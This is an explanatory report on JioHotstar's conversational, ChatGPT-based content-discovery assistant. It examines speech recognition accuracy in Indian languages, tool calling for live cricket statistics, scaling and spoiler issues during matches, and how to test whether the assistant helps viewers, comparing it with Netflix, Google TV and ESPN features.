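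*When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting* (2026) describes a video search system in which a language model rewrites queries to suit each user. The system starts its ordinary search and the rewriting at the same time. It also stores, in advance, up to 50 results for each of many known queries, which make up about 83% of incoming queries. Once the model has rewritten a query, the system can look up the stored results instead of running a second full search. A small relevance model then removes results that aren't relevant enough to the original query.

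JioHotstar could reuse stored results for requests such as "romantic comedy", which many people will make in almost the same words. The request about visiting parents is harder, but a language model could reduce it to something like "light family films", and JioHotstar could then use stored results for that. JioStar has not published the assistant's response times or said whether it stores results this way.

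## How well can it understand Hindi and other Indian languages?

The assistant probably understands most Hindi requests if it uses one of OpenAI's newer speech models. In tests on phone conversations, one such model made about one error for every ten words of Hindi, and two to four times as many errors in Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. JioStar has not published accuracy figures or named its model, so the best evidence comes from tests of models it might be using.

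Most of JioHotstar's cricket audience watches in an Indian language. In June 2026, Ishan Chatterjee, who runs JioStar's sports business, said viewers could follow the IPL in more than 12 languages and that English made up less than 10% of watch time, according to AdTech Today's *Ishan Chatterjee at APOS 2026* (2026). He said regional languages other than Hindi "grew twice as fast as the rest of the field". He didn't give a separate share for Hindi, and someone who prefers Tamil commentary may be happy to search in English. Still, an assistant that works only in Hindi and English, as this one did in April, probably leaves out the preferred language of many viewers.

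### From sound to text

A speech recognition model learns from recordings paired with transcripts. Software first converts the recording into a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. The model then writes the text a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment based on the sound and the text it has already written. The earlier text helps it guess a muffled word but can also lead it to write a fluent phrase that nobody said.

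The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra one. Because insertions count, the word error rate can exceed 100%. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) reports an error rate of 125.6% for OpenAI's Whisper API on Odia speech about farming.

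The error rate can mislead because it treats every word as equally important. One sample prompt in the publicity that Agency Reporter carried is "Thriller hai but zyada dark nahi chahiye" (roughly, "a thriller, but I don't want it too dark"). If the model drops "nahi" ("not"), it gets one word in seven wrong, an error rate of 14%, but the request becomes one for a very dark thriller. If it instead drops "hai" ("is") and "chahiye" ("want"), the error rate doubles to 29%, but the meaning is still clear.

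Speech models can lose negations. Josh Talks, an Indian media platform that runs a large speech test called Voice of India, counted 45,008 spoken negations in eight languages for *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026). The best of the seven systems compared, from the Indian company Sarvam, dropped 1.03% of them and replaced another 3.85% with a different word. Microsoft's system dropped 5.98% and replaced 10.76%. In one Hindi clip, the speaker said that some people cannot give even a little attention, and Microsoft's system transcribed this as saying that they can. The comparison did not include an OpenAI model.

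The language model that reads the transcript could correct some of these errors. In the thriller request, it could infer from "but" that a contrast is missing. However, "a thriller, but very dark" is also a reasonable request, so the model might miss the error.

### How OpenAI's speech models score

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test because it uses unscripted speech and includes OpenAI's models. It contains 536 hours of phone conversations from 36,691 people in 15 languages. The team divided India into 139 regional clusters and sampled each in proportion to its population. Their version of the word error rate doesn't count valid alternative spellings as errors.

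The table compares their April results for GPT-4o Transcribe, an older OpenAI model, with results Josh Talks published in August for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Sarvam's Saaras v3 and a newer OpenAI model. Figures are error rates in percent, so lower is better.

| Language | GPT-4o Transcribe (April) | OpenAI's realtime model (August) | Gemini 3 Pro (August) | Saaras v3 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
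| Hindi | 33.9 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Bengali | 44.9 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Marathi | 55.6 | 20.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Tamil | 64.2 | 23.6 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| Telugu | 69.3 | 30.0 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Malayalam | 97.0 | 37.6 | 16.3 | 12.2 |

Josh Talks called the newer OpenAI model "GPT Realtime" in this report and "OpenAI Realtime Whisper" in *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026). The scores in the two reports are almost identical, so both names most likely refer to GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the live transcription model that OpenAI sells through its API.

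The newer model is far better than GPT-4o Transcribe. Gemini 3 Pro's Hindi error rate also fell between the two releases, from 6.0% to 4.7%, so scoring may have changed slightly, but that drop is much too small to explain OpenAI's improvement. If JioStar launched the assistant with an older model and has since switched, the assistant's Hindi could have improved a lot since Business Today found it misreading prompts in April.

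OpenAI's model still made more than twice as many errors in Hindi as either competitor in the table. If each word independently had a 10.3% chance of being wrong, a seven-word request would have about a 47% chance of being transcribed perfectly (0.897⁷). At Saaras v3's 3.8% error rate, the chance would be about 76%. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings, so more requests would be transcribed perfectly than these figures suggest, and many of the remaining errors would be harmless.

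The speech in Voice of India may also be harder to transcribe than requests to an app. Its speakers were chatting with each other over a narrowband phone connection, while a JioHotstar viewer speaks directly to a device, probably more carefully. Speech read aloud is easier still to transcribe. In Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026), GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 64.2% on Tamil phone conversations but 18.6% on FLEURS, a public test in which people read prepared sentences. Requests to the assistant are probably between the two in difficulty.

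However, requests are short ("romantic comedy" takes about a second to say), which gives a model less context. Amazon's system made errors on 18.7% of words in Voice of India clips under two seconds, compared with 10.5% in clips over five seconds.

The gap between Hindi and the southern languages appears in other tests too. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) reports average error rates for Gemini 3 Flash of 14.5% across eight Hindi datasets and 32.9% across five in Kannada. Part of this gap comes from how word error rates are usually calculated. Malayalam and Kannada speakers often join neighbouring words, and a correct transcript that joins or splits them differently can still be counted as having errors. When *SCRIBE* (Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this, one system's error rate on Malayalam legal texts fell from 44.5% to 30.3%, and much of the remaining error was in punctuation.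 However, Voice of India accepts many such variations and still shows a large gap.

### Mixed languages and two scripts

Many Indians use two languages in one sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. In the thriller request, for example, "thriller", "but" and "dark" are English, and the other four words are Hindi. A model set up to recognize only Hindi may replace an English word with a Hindi one that sounds similar. This is a particular problem for film searches, because people often name genres and moods in English.

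For *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,062 people from 102 districts to describe pictures aloud in Hindi, then tested ten speech models on the recordings. Every model substituted wrong words for English words more often than for Hindi words. Google's Chirp 3 did so for 10.2% of Hindi words and 12.8% of English words, while Shrutam, an open model built for Hindi, did so for 12.8% and 28.3%. An assistant can therefore handle mixed speech well, but supporting both languages doesn't guarantee that it will.

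Code-mixing also makes speech models harder to score. The word "doctor" in a Hindi sentence can be correctly written in the Latin alphabet or in Hindi's Devanagari script, and many Hindi words have more than one accepted spelling. Pulikodan and colleagues had three people transcribe each recording, and all three transcripts matched for only 0.6% of recordings. When the researchers accepted a word that matched any of the three transcripts, the average error rate across the ten models fell from 24.8% to 17.8%.

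For JioHotstar, the choice of script matters mainly if the next step is keyword search. A request for "थ्रिलर" won't match the label "thriller" unless the software treats them as the same word. A language model can easily make that connection.

### Names, accents and background noise

The name of a film or actor may be the only important part of a request. Josh Talks gives the example of a two-second clip of someone saying the name of Amitabh Bachchan, one of India's most famous actors. The test accepts 48 spellings, and several systems produced one of them. GPT-4o Transcribe wrote something close to "Amita Bachan" in Devanagari. A version of OpenAI's open Whisper model wrote "I m not a cent", and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote "I am David Chen".

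Some of these errors are more serious than others. JioHotstar could compare "Amita Bachan" with the names in its catalogue and find the right actor, but nothing in "I am David Chen" points to him. Some speech services let developers supply a list of expected names, which should help, but JioHotstar's catalogue contains far more names than such a list would normally hold.

Accuracy also depends on where the speaker comes from. Bhogale and colleagues averaged four models' error rates by district, and the averages ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in part of Kerala. Most districts in the main Hindi-speaking states were below 10%. Error rates were 55–65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers who had moved to Tamil Nadu.

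An assistant that works well in Hindi could work much worse for some of the people whom India's census counts as Hindi speakers. The census groups Bhojpuri, spoken mainly in eastern Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, with Hindi. But in the August results, OpenAI's realtime model had an error rate of 31.2% in Bhojpuri, three times its rate in Hindi.

Background noise is a concern because people use the assistant while watching something. Cricket commentary is especially difficult because the model has to separate the user's speech from the commentator's. In tests by Pulikodan and colleagues, the error rate rose by 34.1 percentage points between the quietest and noisiest recordings for OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, but by only 3.7 for IndicConformer, an open model made for Indian languages. Whisper-large-v3 dates from 2023, so the assistant may well use a better model. The JioHotstar app could also mute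 its own video while listening, though it couldn't mute a separate television.

### Understanding what the words refer to

Even with a perfect transcript, the language model must correctly interpret what the viewer means. Someone might ask for "something like the old saas-bahu serials". "Saas" means mother-in-law and "bahu" means daughter-in-law, but together they refer to a genre of Indian family drama, so a literal translation would miss most of the request.

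OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of this kind of knowledge. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts to write 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a common mix of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten areas of culture, including media and entertainment, and sports and recreation. For each question, experts listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. Another AI model checks the answer against this list, and the score is the share of available points the answer earns.

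OpenAI said its models had improved significantly on IndQA but still had "substantial room for improvement". The scores are hard to translate into a success rate for ordinary requests, because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed. This filtering could also make OpenAI's models look worse relative to competitors' models. Because the questions differ between languages, OpenAI warned against using the scores to compare a model's ability in different languages, such as Hindi and Tamil.

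IndQA also uses written questions rather than speech, and a model could answer questions about Indian cinema well without being good at choosing a film for someone. It still gives some reason to expect occasional mistakes with cultural references, even when the assistant recognizes every word correctly.

### Does switching languages make the suggestions worse?

JioStar promises in its publicity that switching between Hindi and English does not affect the suggestions. It has not published a test to support this, and the independent evidence makes it doubtful that the promise always holds.

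*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. The researchers tested eleven live transcription systems in October and November on 400 recordings, each made by joining clips in two languages, and checked whether each system kept both. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and a version of Whisper that the researchers ran themselves lost the other language in 86–99% of recordings. Selecting both languages cut this to 33–46%. Two OpenAI models, GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Realtime-Whisper, lost it in at most 20%, even with only English selected.

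OpenAI's current models therefore seem relatively good, though not perfect, at following a change of language. The recordings covered many language pairs, not just Hindi and English, and changed language between sentences. Switching within a sentence, as in the thriller request, may be harder.

Quality can also fall after transcription. Pulikodan and colleagues tested whether embedding models could use a written Hindi description to find the matching picture among 3,701. All five models they tried in both languages did better with English machine translations of the descriptions. One ranked the correct picture first 10.3% of the time with Hindi and 13.5% with English. The test used pictures rather than films, and none of these models came from OpenAI, but JioHotstar could face the same problem if it uses embeddings to compare Hindi requests with English synopses. Having the language model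 translate each request into English before the search might help.

JioStar could test its claim fairly easily. It could collect several hundred real requests, have people say each one in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two, and ask viewers to rate the suggestions without knowing which version produced them. Similar ratings would support the claim for Hindi and English. JioStar would need to repeat the test for Tamil, Telugu or any other language it adds, since good results in Hindi are only weak evidence that the system works well in other languages.

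## How can it answer questions about a live match?

The assistant needs current data from outside the language model to answer questions about a match in progress, because the model's training ended before the match began. JioStar has not said which data the assistant uses, but the sample questions in its publicity show roughly what it would need.

### What each question needs

One sample question published by Digital Terminal is "Who is the top scorer right now?" The answer can change with every ball, so the software has to check a live score feed, which scorers update after each delivery. A question about a player's record last season needs a statistics database instead. "Show me that last wicket again" is a request for video of a batter's dismissal. A score feed could supply the batter's name and how they got out, but the app would also need to find the dismissal in the video.

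| Request | Data needed | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is the top scorer right now?" | Live score feed | An answer that is a few balls out of date |
| A player's strike rate last season | Statistics database | The wrong player or season |
| "Show me that last wicket again" | Video indexed by time | The wrong clip, or only a written description |

Even the first question is ambiguous, because "top scorer" could mean the batter with the most runs in this innings, the match or the whole tournament. If the viewer has a match open, the app can send its details along with the question, which would help the model choose between these meanings.

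Some answers need both live and historical data. During a Test match against England in January 2026, Cricket Australia's app showed fans that Travis Head's 172 runs were his fifth-highest total in a Test, a ranking that depended on data from his earlier matches. According to Microsoft's *Cricket Australia uses AI Insights to bring fans closer to the action*, the feature combines OpenAI's GPT-5 with official scorecards going back to 1886, which took three months to integrate. Fans can also ask follow-up questions.

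This is a useful comparison for JioHotstar because it also pairs an OpenAI model with live cricket. But Microsoft supplied the technology and was promoting it, and its article includes no error rates or response times.

### How a model calls an outside tool

Developers often connect a model to live data through tool calling, which OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks into five steps. First, the developer's software sends the model a question and a description of each available tool. One tool might look up batting records and need the player, competition and season. Second, the model responds with a tool call, with the tool's name and the values to use. Third, the software runs the lookup. Fourth, it sends the result to the model. Fifth, the model writes the answer. In OpenAI's example, the lookup finds the temperature in Paris, and the model puts it in a sentence.

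Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* explains that the model only requests the lookup, and the developer's code carries it out. JioStar could therefore check each request before running it and, for example, reject one for a season that doesn't exist. The lookup is another form of grounding, using match data instead of catalogue records.

Tool calling can still go wrong. The model might answer from memory without using the tool, although OpenAI's API lets developers require a tool call. It might look up the wrong season or copy a number incorrectly into its reply. The app could prevent copying errors by displaying the figure straight from the database next to the model's sentence.

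### Working out a strike rate

Chatterjee, the head of JioStar's sports business, gave an example at APOS in June, according to AdTech Today. He said someone watching the Rajasthan Royals bat could ask for Vaibhav Suryavanshi's strike rate "in the last IPL to date" and get the answer from ChatGPT.

A batter's strike rate is the number of runs they score per 100 balls:

strike rate = (runs scored / balls faced) × 100

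Suppose a batter scores 60 runs from 30 balls in one match and 10 from 20 in the next. The batter's strike rate across both matches is (70 / 50) × 100 = 140. Averaging the separate strike rates, 200 and 50, gives 125, which is wrong because the batter faced more balls in the first match. The software therefore needs the total runs and balls, not a list of strike rates from match reports. It also has to exclude wides, deliveries too far from the batter to hit, because they don't count as balls faced.

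A good language model can easily do this division, but it may not have the right numbers. If its training ended before the season did, it can't have the final totals. For an older season, it may mix up figures from different dates. A database avoids both problems if someone keeps it up to date.

The software also has to interpret "the last IPL to date," which could mean the previous season or the current one so far. A figure for the current season would change every time Suryavanshi faced a ball. The assistant could avoid confusion by naming the season in its answer.

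Without a database, a model might make up a plausible figure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 55% for the related GPT-6.2 Sol.

The 59% rate applies only to the questions Astra didn't answer correctly, not to all its answers. If a model with that rate answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline to answer about 16. Astra also had the second-highest accuracy in the test, but when it lacked the answer, it often gave a wrong one instead of declining.

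JioStar has not said which model the assistant uses, so these rates may not apply to it. The test also covers many topics besides cricket. But it shows that even a very capable model can't be relied on to decline to answer when it lacks a statistic, which is a strong reason to require a lookup.

### Finding the last wicket

JioStar's video system, JAMS, could help the assistant find moments in a match. Such systems typically divide video into short segments, use AI models to label the people, objects and actions in each one, and transcribe the speech. They store every label with a start and end time, so other software can search for a moment and play it.

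Ram's examples at APOS were about shopping, such as identifying the shirt or shoes someone on screen is wearing. According to Marketing Mind, Seshadri called JAMS part of the "derivative layer" of AI, meaning it extracts information from existing video instead of generating new video. It is unclear whether the assistant uses JAMS, and no published source appears to say that JAMS can index a match while it is being played.

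JioHotstar may not need JAMS to replay a wicket. If the score feed records the time of each ball and uses the same clock as the video, the app can play the video from a few seconds before the dismissal to a few seconds after. Video indexing would be more useful for details that scorers don't normally record, such as a fielder colliding with a teammate.

JioStar also uses the name JAMS for the JioStar GenAI Media Studio, a system for producing new programmes with AI. Akash Ambani introduced it at Reliance's shareholder meeting in June, according to *JioStar bets big on AI with new content studio JAMS*. It is unclear whether the two are parts of one project or just share a name.

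### What if millions of people ask at once?

JioHotstar drew its record audience on 8 March 2026, when India beat New Zealand in the men's T20 World Cup final. Reliance Industries reported a peak of 72.5 million simultaneous streams. Cricket's governing body, the ICC (2026), reported the previous record as 65.2 million, set three days earlier during India's semi-final against England.

Some early reports gave much higher numbers for the final. SportzPower's *India-NZ T20WC final logs record concurrent viewership of 821m* (2026) put concurrent viewership at 745 million when the last wicket fell and 821 million later. Both figures are implausible for a service that averaged about 500 million monthly users that quarter. They were probably total views, which can count the same person several times. For the semi-final, the ICC listed 619 million views separately from the peak of 65.2 million.

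JioStar has not published how many people use the assistant during matches, but some simple assumptions show how much demand could vary. Suppose there are 72.5 million viewers, and 1% of them ask one question each over five minutes:

725,000 questions / 300 seconds = about 2,400 per second

Now suppose a wicket falls and 5% ask about it within 30 seconds:

3,625,000 questions / 30 seconds = about 121,000 per second

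The second rate is 50 times the first. Tool calling increases the load because each question needs at least two requests to the model, or about 242,000 per second after the wicket. The 5% assumption may be too high, especially because many people watch on televisions, where the assistant probably isn't available.

JioHotstar has experience with sudden surges. According to AdTech Today, Seshadri said subscription requests reach nearly 5 million per minute during big events. But handling a subscription request takes far less computing power than running a large language model, and JioHotstar depends on OpenAI's servers for the model.

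Caching, or reusing stored answers, would probably help most. After a wicket, most people will ask roughly the same thing, so the model could write one answer in each language. If stored answers covered 90% of the questions, only about 12,000 per second would need a new one. The service would still have to convert each person's speech to text and recognise that "Who's out?" and "What just happened?" can have the same answer. Caching could also speed up common film searches.

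Cricket Australia's app similarly publishes regular short updates during matches, according to Microsoft's *From grassroots to elite*. Many fans can read the same update, so the model doesn't have to write one for each.

Stored answers can quickly become wrong, though. The top scorer may change on the next ball, and a video review may overturn the umpire's decision that a batter is out. JioHotstar would need to replace the stored answer whenever the score feed changed.

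A queue would prevent the system from failing under the load, but people would have to wait. If JioHotstar could answer 40,000 questions per second, it would answer 1.2 million in the 30 seconds after the wicket. The other 2.4 million would take another minute, and by then play might have resumed and some viewers would have lost interest.

JioHotstar could also limit how many questions each person can ask in a minute, or temporarily show a scorecard instead of a written answer. The scorecard would work well for a question about the top scorer, but would be less helpful to a newcomer asking why the batter was out. JioStar does not appear to have said which of these methods it uses.

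### Answers that spoil the match

A correct answer can still spoil the match because streaming video runs behind live play. The service compresses the video, divides it into short pieces and sends them over the internet. The viewer's device then stores a few seconds of video before playing it, so that a brief loss of connection doesn't interrupt the picture. The delay varies between services and devices but can be 30 seconds or more. A score is only a few characters of text, so it can arrive much sooner.

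Suppose the video is 30 seconds behind the match and the score feed is 5 seconds behind. If a viewer asks for the score just after a wicket reaches the feed, the assistant could reveal the wicket 25 seconds before the viewer sees it. It could be worse if the viewer asks to see "that last wicket again", since the app might play a dismissal they haven't seen yet.

The app can avoid this by sending the viewer's position in the video with each question. The software would then look up the score at that point in the match, not the latest one. This would also help people who have paused the match or started it late, since "right now" means the point they have reached. Using the viewer's position makes caching a little harder, because people watching with different delays may need different answers. But the service could store one answer for each ball and send each viewer the right one.

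This won't work as well when someone watches on a television and asks on a phone. Digital Terminal described the assistant as a "second screen" for live cricket, but the phone may have no information about how far the television picture is behind the match. The app could ask whether the viewer wants the latest score or, if the same account is streaming on the television, get the stream's position from there. JioStar has not said whether the assistant adjusts its answers for stream delay. Business Today's *JioHotstar x ChatGPT first impressions* (2026) doesn't mention whether live answers arrived ahead of the video.

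## Does asking in conversation help people find something to watch?

JioStar has not published evidence that the assistant helps viewers find something to watch. Its main figure, that more than 60% of users choose voice over text, doesn't measure whether people watch what the assistant suggests or stay longer on JioHotstar.

The 61% figure is compatible with almost any level of use. It would be the same whether 6,100 of the 10,000 people who tried the assistant in a month spoke to it or 61 million of 100 million did. AdTech Today nevertheless presented the figure as a sign of "encouraging consumer adoption", and Indian Broadcasting World called adoption "strong".

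Angel One's *JioStar Taps AI to Upgrade Shopping and Streaming Experience* (2026), a July summary of a Bloomberg report, makes it clearer that the 60% refers to people who use conversational search, not to JioHotstar's whole audience. As of early December, JioStar does not appear to have released a newer usage figure.

Judging by the figure, many people seem comfortable talking to the app, though some may speak only because voice is the default. JioStar could check this by opening the keyboard first for a random half of users. If most of them still switched to voice, that would show that they prefer it.

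Kiran Mani, who runs JioStar's digital business, made a stronger claim in BestMediaInfo's *JioStar's Kiran Mani* (2026). He said AI was shortening the time people spend browsing, but the article contains no figures. He was talking about AI in general, and he described conversational AI as an area for future growth. He also said the measure of success would be real outcomes, not just adoption, which is a good standard for the assistant too.

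### An experiment that could answer the question

Comparing people who use the assistant with people who don't would give a misleading result. People probably open the assistant when they are stuck, so they might take longer to choose than someone returning for the next episode of a series, even if the assistant helped them a great deal. Or the first people to try it might be JioHotstar's keenest viewers, who would have watched more anyway.

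Random assignment avoids both problems. JioStar would take a set of accounts, show the assistant to a randomly chosen half and hide it from the rest. It would then compare everyone in the first group with everyone in the second, including people who had the assistant but never tapped the icon. Leaving those people out would bias the comparison again, because the first group would then include only people who chose to use the assistant. JioStar should also assign whole accounts instead of single devices, since a family might ask on a phone and watch on a television.

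No single measure would be enough, because a poor assistant could do well on any one of them.

| Measure | Sign of improvement | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first play | Viewers start something sooner | They may quickly start something they dislike |
| Sessions ending without a play | Fewer | Someone who only wanted a cricket score counts as a failure |
| Completion | Viewers finish more of what they start | Short titles are easier to finish |
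| Return visits | Viewers come back more often | Habits change slowly, so a short test may miss the effect |
| Variety of titles watched | Viewing spreads across more of the catalogue | Random suggestions could also increase variety |

Time to first play is the trickiest of these. Suppose that in 100 sessions without the assistant, 80 viewers start something after an average of three minutes and 20 give up. With the assistant, the same 80 viewers still take three minutes, but 10 of those who would have given up find something after ten minutes. The average time to first play is now:

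((80 × 3) + (10 × 10)) / 90 = about 3.8 minutes

The average has gone up even though ten people are better off and nobody is worse off. JioStar would therefore need to report this measure alongside the share of sessions that end without the viewer playing anything.

The experiment would also have to be large, because most people who have the assistant may not use it. A common rule of thumb for comparing two percentages is:

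accounts needed in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

In this formula, p is the usual share of sessions that end without a play, and d is the change the experiment should be able to detect. An experiment of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a change of d at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The formula assumes one session per account because sessions from the same account tend to be similar.

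Suppose 20% of sessions normally end without a play, and the assistant cuts this to 15% for people who use it. If everyone offered the assistant used it, JioStar would need about 1,000 accounts in each group to detect the difference. If one in 20 used it, the drop across everyone offered it would be 0.25 percentage points, and JioStar would need about 410,000 accounts in each group. JioStar has an audience of hundreds of millions, which is more than enough to run this experiment.

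The experiment should last at least a couple of months, because people may try a new icon out of curiosity and then forget about it, or they may need several attempts to learn what to ask. Product chief Bharath Ram said at APOS, according to AdTech Today, that once a service gets out of the way and gives people what they want, "the retention cycle kicks in automatically". If Ram is right, viewers on accounts with the assistant should return more often than those on accounts without it, which a longer test would help check.

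JioStar would need to analyse live cricket separately. Someone who opens the app for an India match already knows what to watch, so the assistant can hardly shorten their search. For questions about a match, better measures would be whether the answers were correct and whether people kept watching afterwards.

JioStar may already have run an experiment like this, since large streaming services routinely test new features this way. If so, it doesn't appear to have published the results.

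### What other services have tried

Vijay Seshadri exaggerated when he said at APOS that "nothing much has changed in content discovery" for 15 to 20 years. Recommendation software has improved a lot in that time, and other services offered conversational search before JioHotstar did. According to Marketing-Interactive, the American streaming service Tubi launched Rabbit AI in its mobile app at the end of 2023, using GPT-4 to answer requests such as "shark movies that are funny". Amazon's Fire TV let people ask Alexa for titles by plot, character or quotation.

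Netflix has tried at least three versions of conversational search. The first is the closest to JioHotstar's assistant because it used OpenAI's technology. MacRumors' *Netflix's New AI Search Feature Will Understand Your Viewing Moods* (2025) reports that the test began with selected users of Apple's mobile devices in Australia and New Zealand, and Netflix planned to extend it to the United States. Netflix's *Unveiling Our Innovative New TV Experience* called it a "small opt-in beta" and gave "I want something funny and upbeat" as a sample request.

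The test was still small a year later, in April 2026, when Netflix described it on a help page as an early preview for a limited group on iPhones and iPads. Users could switch back to standard search at any time, and Netflix asked them whether the results were helpful and why. Netflix never fully rolled it out, according to *넷플릭스 AI 디스커버, 채팅창 없이 테마 고른다…유튜브 맞서 시청 ‘질’ 내세운다* (송, 2026), a Korean article that draws on the trade site Tubefilter.

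Netflix does not appear to have published its reasons or any results, so it is unclear whether the feature failed. Netflix may have disliked the results, found the feature too expensive, or decided to build its own.

The second version is a voice search for televisions, which Netflix was testing with some American members in May 2026. The best account of it is *Netflix has its own, impressive AI-powered voice search*, by the technology reporter Roettgers, who used it for several days and was impressed by how well it handled odd requests. When Roettgers said "I like the music of Brian Eno, what should I watch", Netflix suggested *Abstract: The Art of Design*, a documentary series. A request for fun children's shows about death produced *A Series of Unfortunate Events* and *Raising Dion*, which Roettgers thought were both good choices.

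Netflix's search also made mistakes. The speech recognition transcribed "Blaxploitation", a genre of 1970s American film, as "Black exploitation", and the search then refused the request. A search for Cantonese comedies went well until Roettgers tapped a button to make the results "more quirky". Netflix then suggested *BoJack Horseman*, an American cartoon, as a Cantonese comedy. The software seems to have given the new instruction too much weight relative to the original request. JioHotstar's assistant offers similar buttons, so it could make the same mistake.

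This was one reporter's experience, with no count of successes and failures and no comparison with ordinary search. Roettgers's account is still more informative than Business Today's two-day test of the JioHotstar assistant, because it includes many of the requests and the titles that came back.

Netflix's newest version, AI Discover, doesn't use conversation. Netflix built the feature itself, as a tab in its television app. Cobb (2026) reports in *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App* that it begins with themes such as "Scare Me", "Family Movie Night" and "Quick Watches". Choosing one brings up a list of titles and then more specific themes. Viewers can ask for "Something Different" or tell Netflix not to suggest a title again. 송 reports that Netflix left out a box for typed requests partly because typing on a television is awkward, and that it is still exploring how viewers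 should express what they want.

AI Discover should also give Netflix better evidence than the 2025 test did. People had to opt in to that test, so those who used the search were probably unusually interested in AI or unusually frustrated with browsing. Members can't sign up for AI Discover, and those who have it can't hide the tab. If Netflix chooses these members at random, it can fairly compare them with members who don't have the tab.

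Google and Disney have similar features. Google brought its Gemini model to Google TV, its television software, in November 2025, according to Priyadarshini (2026), in *OpenAI and Reliance Join Hands to Transform Content Discovery on JioHotstar*. Roettgers used it in May 2026 and found it stricter than Netflix's search. Gemini refused a request for "steamy TV shows", while Netflix offered plenty. Disney has been testing AI search on Disney+ and its sports service, ESPN. The ESPN version answers sports questions with statistics and related programmes, much like the live sports part of JioHotstar's assistant.

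| Feature | How viewers ask | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix search using OpenAI | Typing in ordinary language | Small opt-in test in April 2026; never fully rolled out, according to 송 |
| Netflix voice search | Speaking to a television | Test with some US members in May 2026 |
| Netflix AI Discover | Choosing themes | Test with some US members from November 2026, due to expand |
| Gemini on Google TV | Speaking to a television | Available in May 2026 |
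| ESPN Search | Asking in ordinary language | Test with some users |
| JioHotstar assistant | Speaking or typing on a phone | Available in India in Hindi and English |

JioHotstar therefore seems to have gone further than Netflix in offering conversational search to its general audience. This reflects the company's confidence, or perhaps its haste, but doesn't show that its assistant works better than Netflix's.

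None of these companies appears to have published a controlled comparison between conversational search and ordinary browsing. The closest evidence is Netflix's live test of its GenRec model, which found a tiny gain. GenRec ranks titles without a conversation, so the result applies only indirectly to JioHotstar's assistant. But it shows how hard it can be to improve on a mature recommendation system, and why JioStar would need a large experiment to detect a small benefit.

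### When conversation is likely to help

Conversation has the clearest advantage when people can describe what they want but can't name a title. A viewer who asks for a crime series that isn't too violent would otherwise have to open one title after another and read the synopses. Roettgers' test offers some support, since Netflix's search found sensible titles for requests that no genre menu would cover.

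91mobiles argues that the assistant could also help shared households find something everyone agrees on, particularly when members watch in different languages. This is plausible because viewers can mention who is watching tonight in a spoken request, which a shared account's history can't show. 91mobiles cautions that much depends on how well the assistant handles mixed languages and regional references, and the publication has no test data.

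Netflix's voice search may even have benefited from being unable to use viewing history. When Roettgers asked for suggestions based on recent viewing, it replied that it couldn't do that yet. If a search ignores history, one person's love of thrillers can't skew the results of a request for a family film, though the search has less information to use when the request is vague.

For group viewing, however, Netflix's "Family Movie Night" theme gives the service much of the same information as a conversation would, with one press of a button. Conversation is more useful for unusual combinations, such as a short comedy in Tamil suitable for both a ten-year-old and a grandparent.

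The third possible benefit is finding little-known titles. According to Angel One, JioStar said conversations give it more context than keywords and can lead people to programmes that an ordinary search might miss. JioStar could support this claim by reporting how often people finish titles they found through the assistant that had never appeared on their home screen, but it has not published any such figure.

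### When it is likely to get in the way

Conversation is usually extra work for someone who already knows the title. Typing the first few letters of *Bigg Boss* brings up the show in most search boxes, and someone halfway through a season can tap the next episode. The assistant would have to transcribe and interpret a whole sentence to reach the same page. The benefit therefore depends on how often viewers open JioHotstar without knowing what they want to watch, which JioStar has not disclosed.

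Even undecided viewers may find it tiring to put a mood into words. Scrolling takes little thought, and people can often recognise something they would enjoy before they can describe it. In Netflix's tests, voice search starts with suggestions such as "I need a good cry", so viewers don't have to invent a request, and AI Discover replaces requests with themes.

Delays also add up. If each reply takes four seconds and the viewer refines the list three times after the first answer, they spend 16 seconds waiting, plus the time it takes to speak. They could glance at dozens of posters in 16 seconds of scrolling. The assistant would still be faster than ten minutes of fruitless browsing, but slower than a home screen that already shows something suitable.

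Speaking can be awkward around other people. Passengers on a crowded train may not want to announce what they feel like watching, and a viewer at home might rather type "steamy TV shows" than say it in front of the family. Up to 40% of the assistant's users type their requests, even though typing takes an extra tap. JioStar has not said why, but privacy and noise are both likely reasons.

Typing is harder on a television, which strengthens the case for voice. But according to Roettgers, the microphone button on a remote control usually opens the television maker's or platform's own search, which mixes results from many services. Netflix and YouTube have enough market power to make the button search only their own catalogues while their apps are open. Smaller services such as Hulu and Disney+ generally don't. JioHotstar may be popular enough in India to negotiate the same arrangement as Netflix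 and YouTube. If not, viewers who press the button might get Google's assistant instead of JioHotstar's.

Conversational search will probably help with a minority of searches and slow many of the others. That supports JioHotstar's decision to keep keyword search alongside it.

### Do language models favour famous titles?

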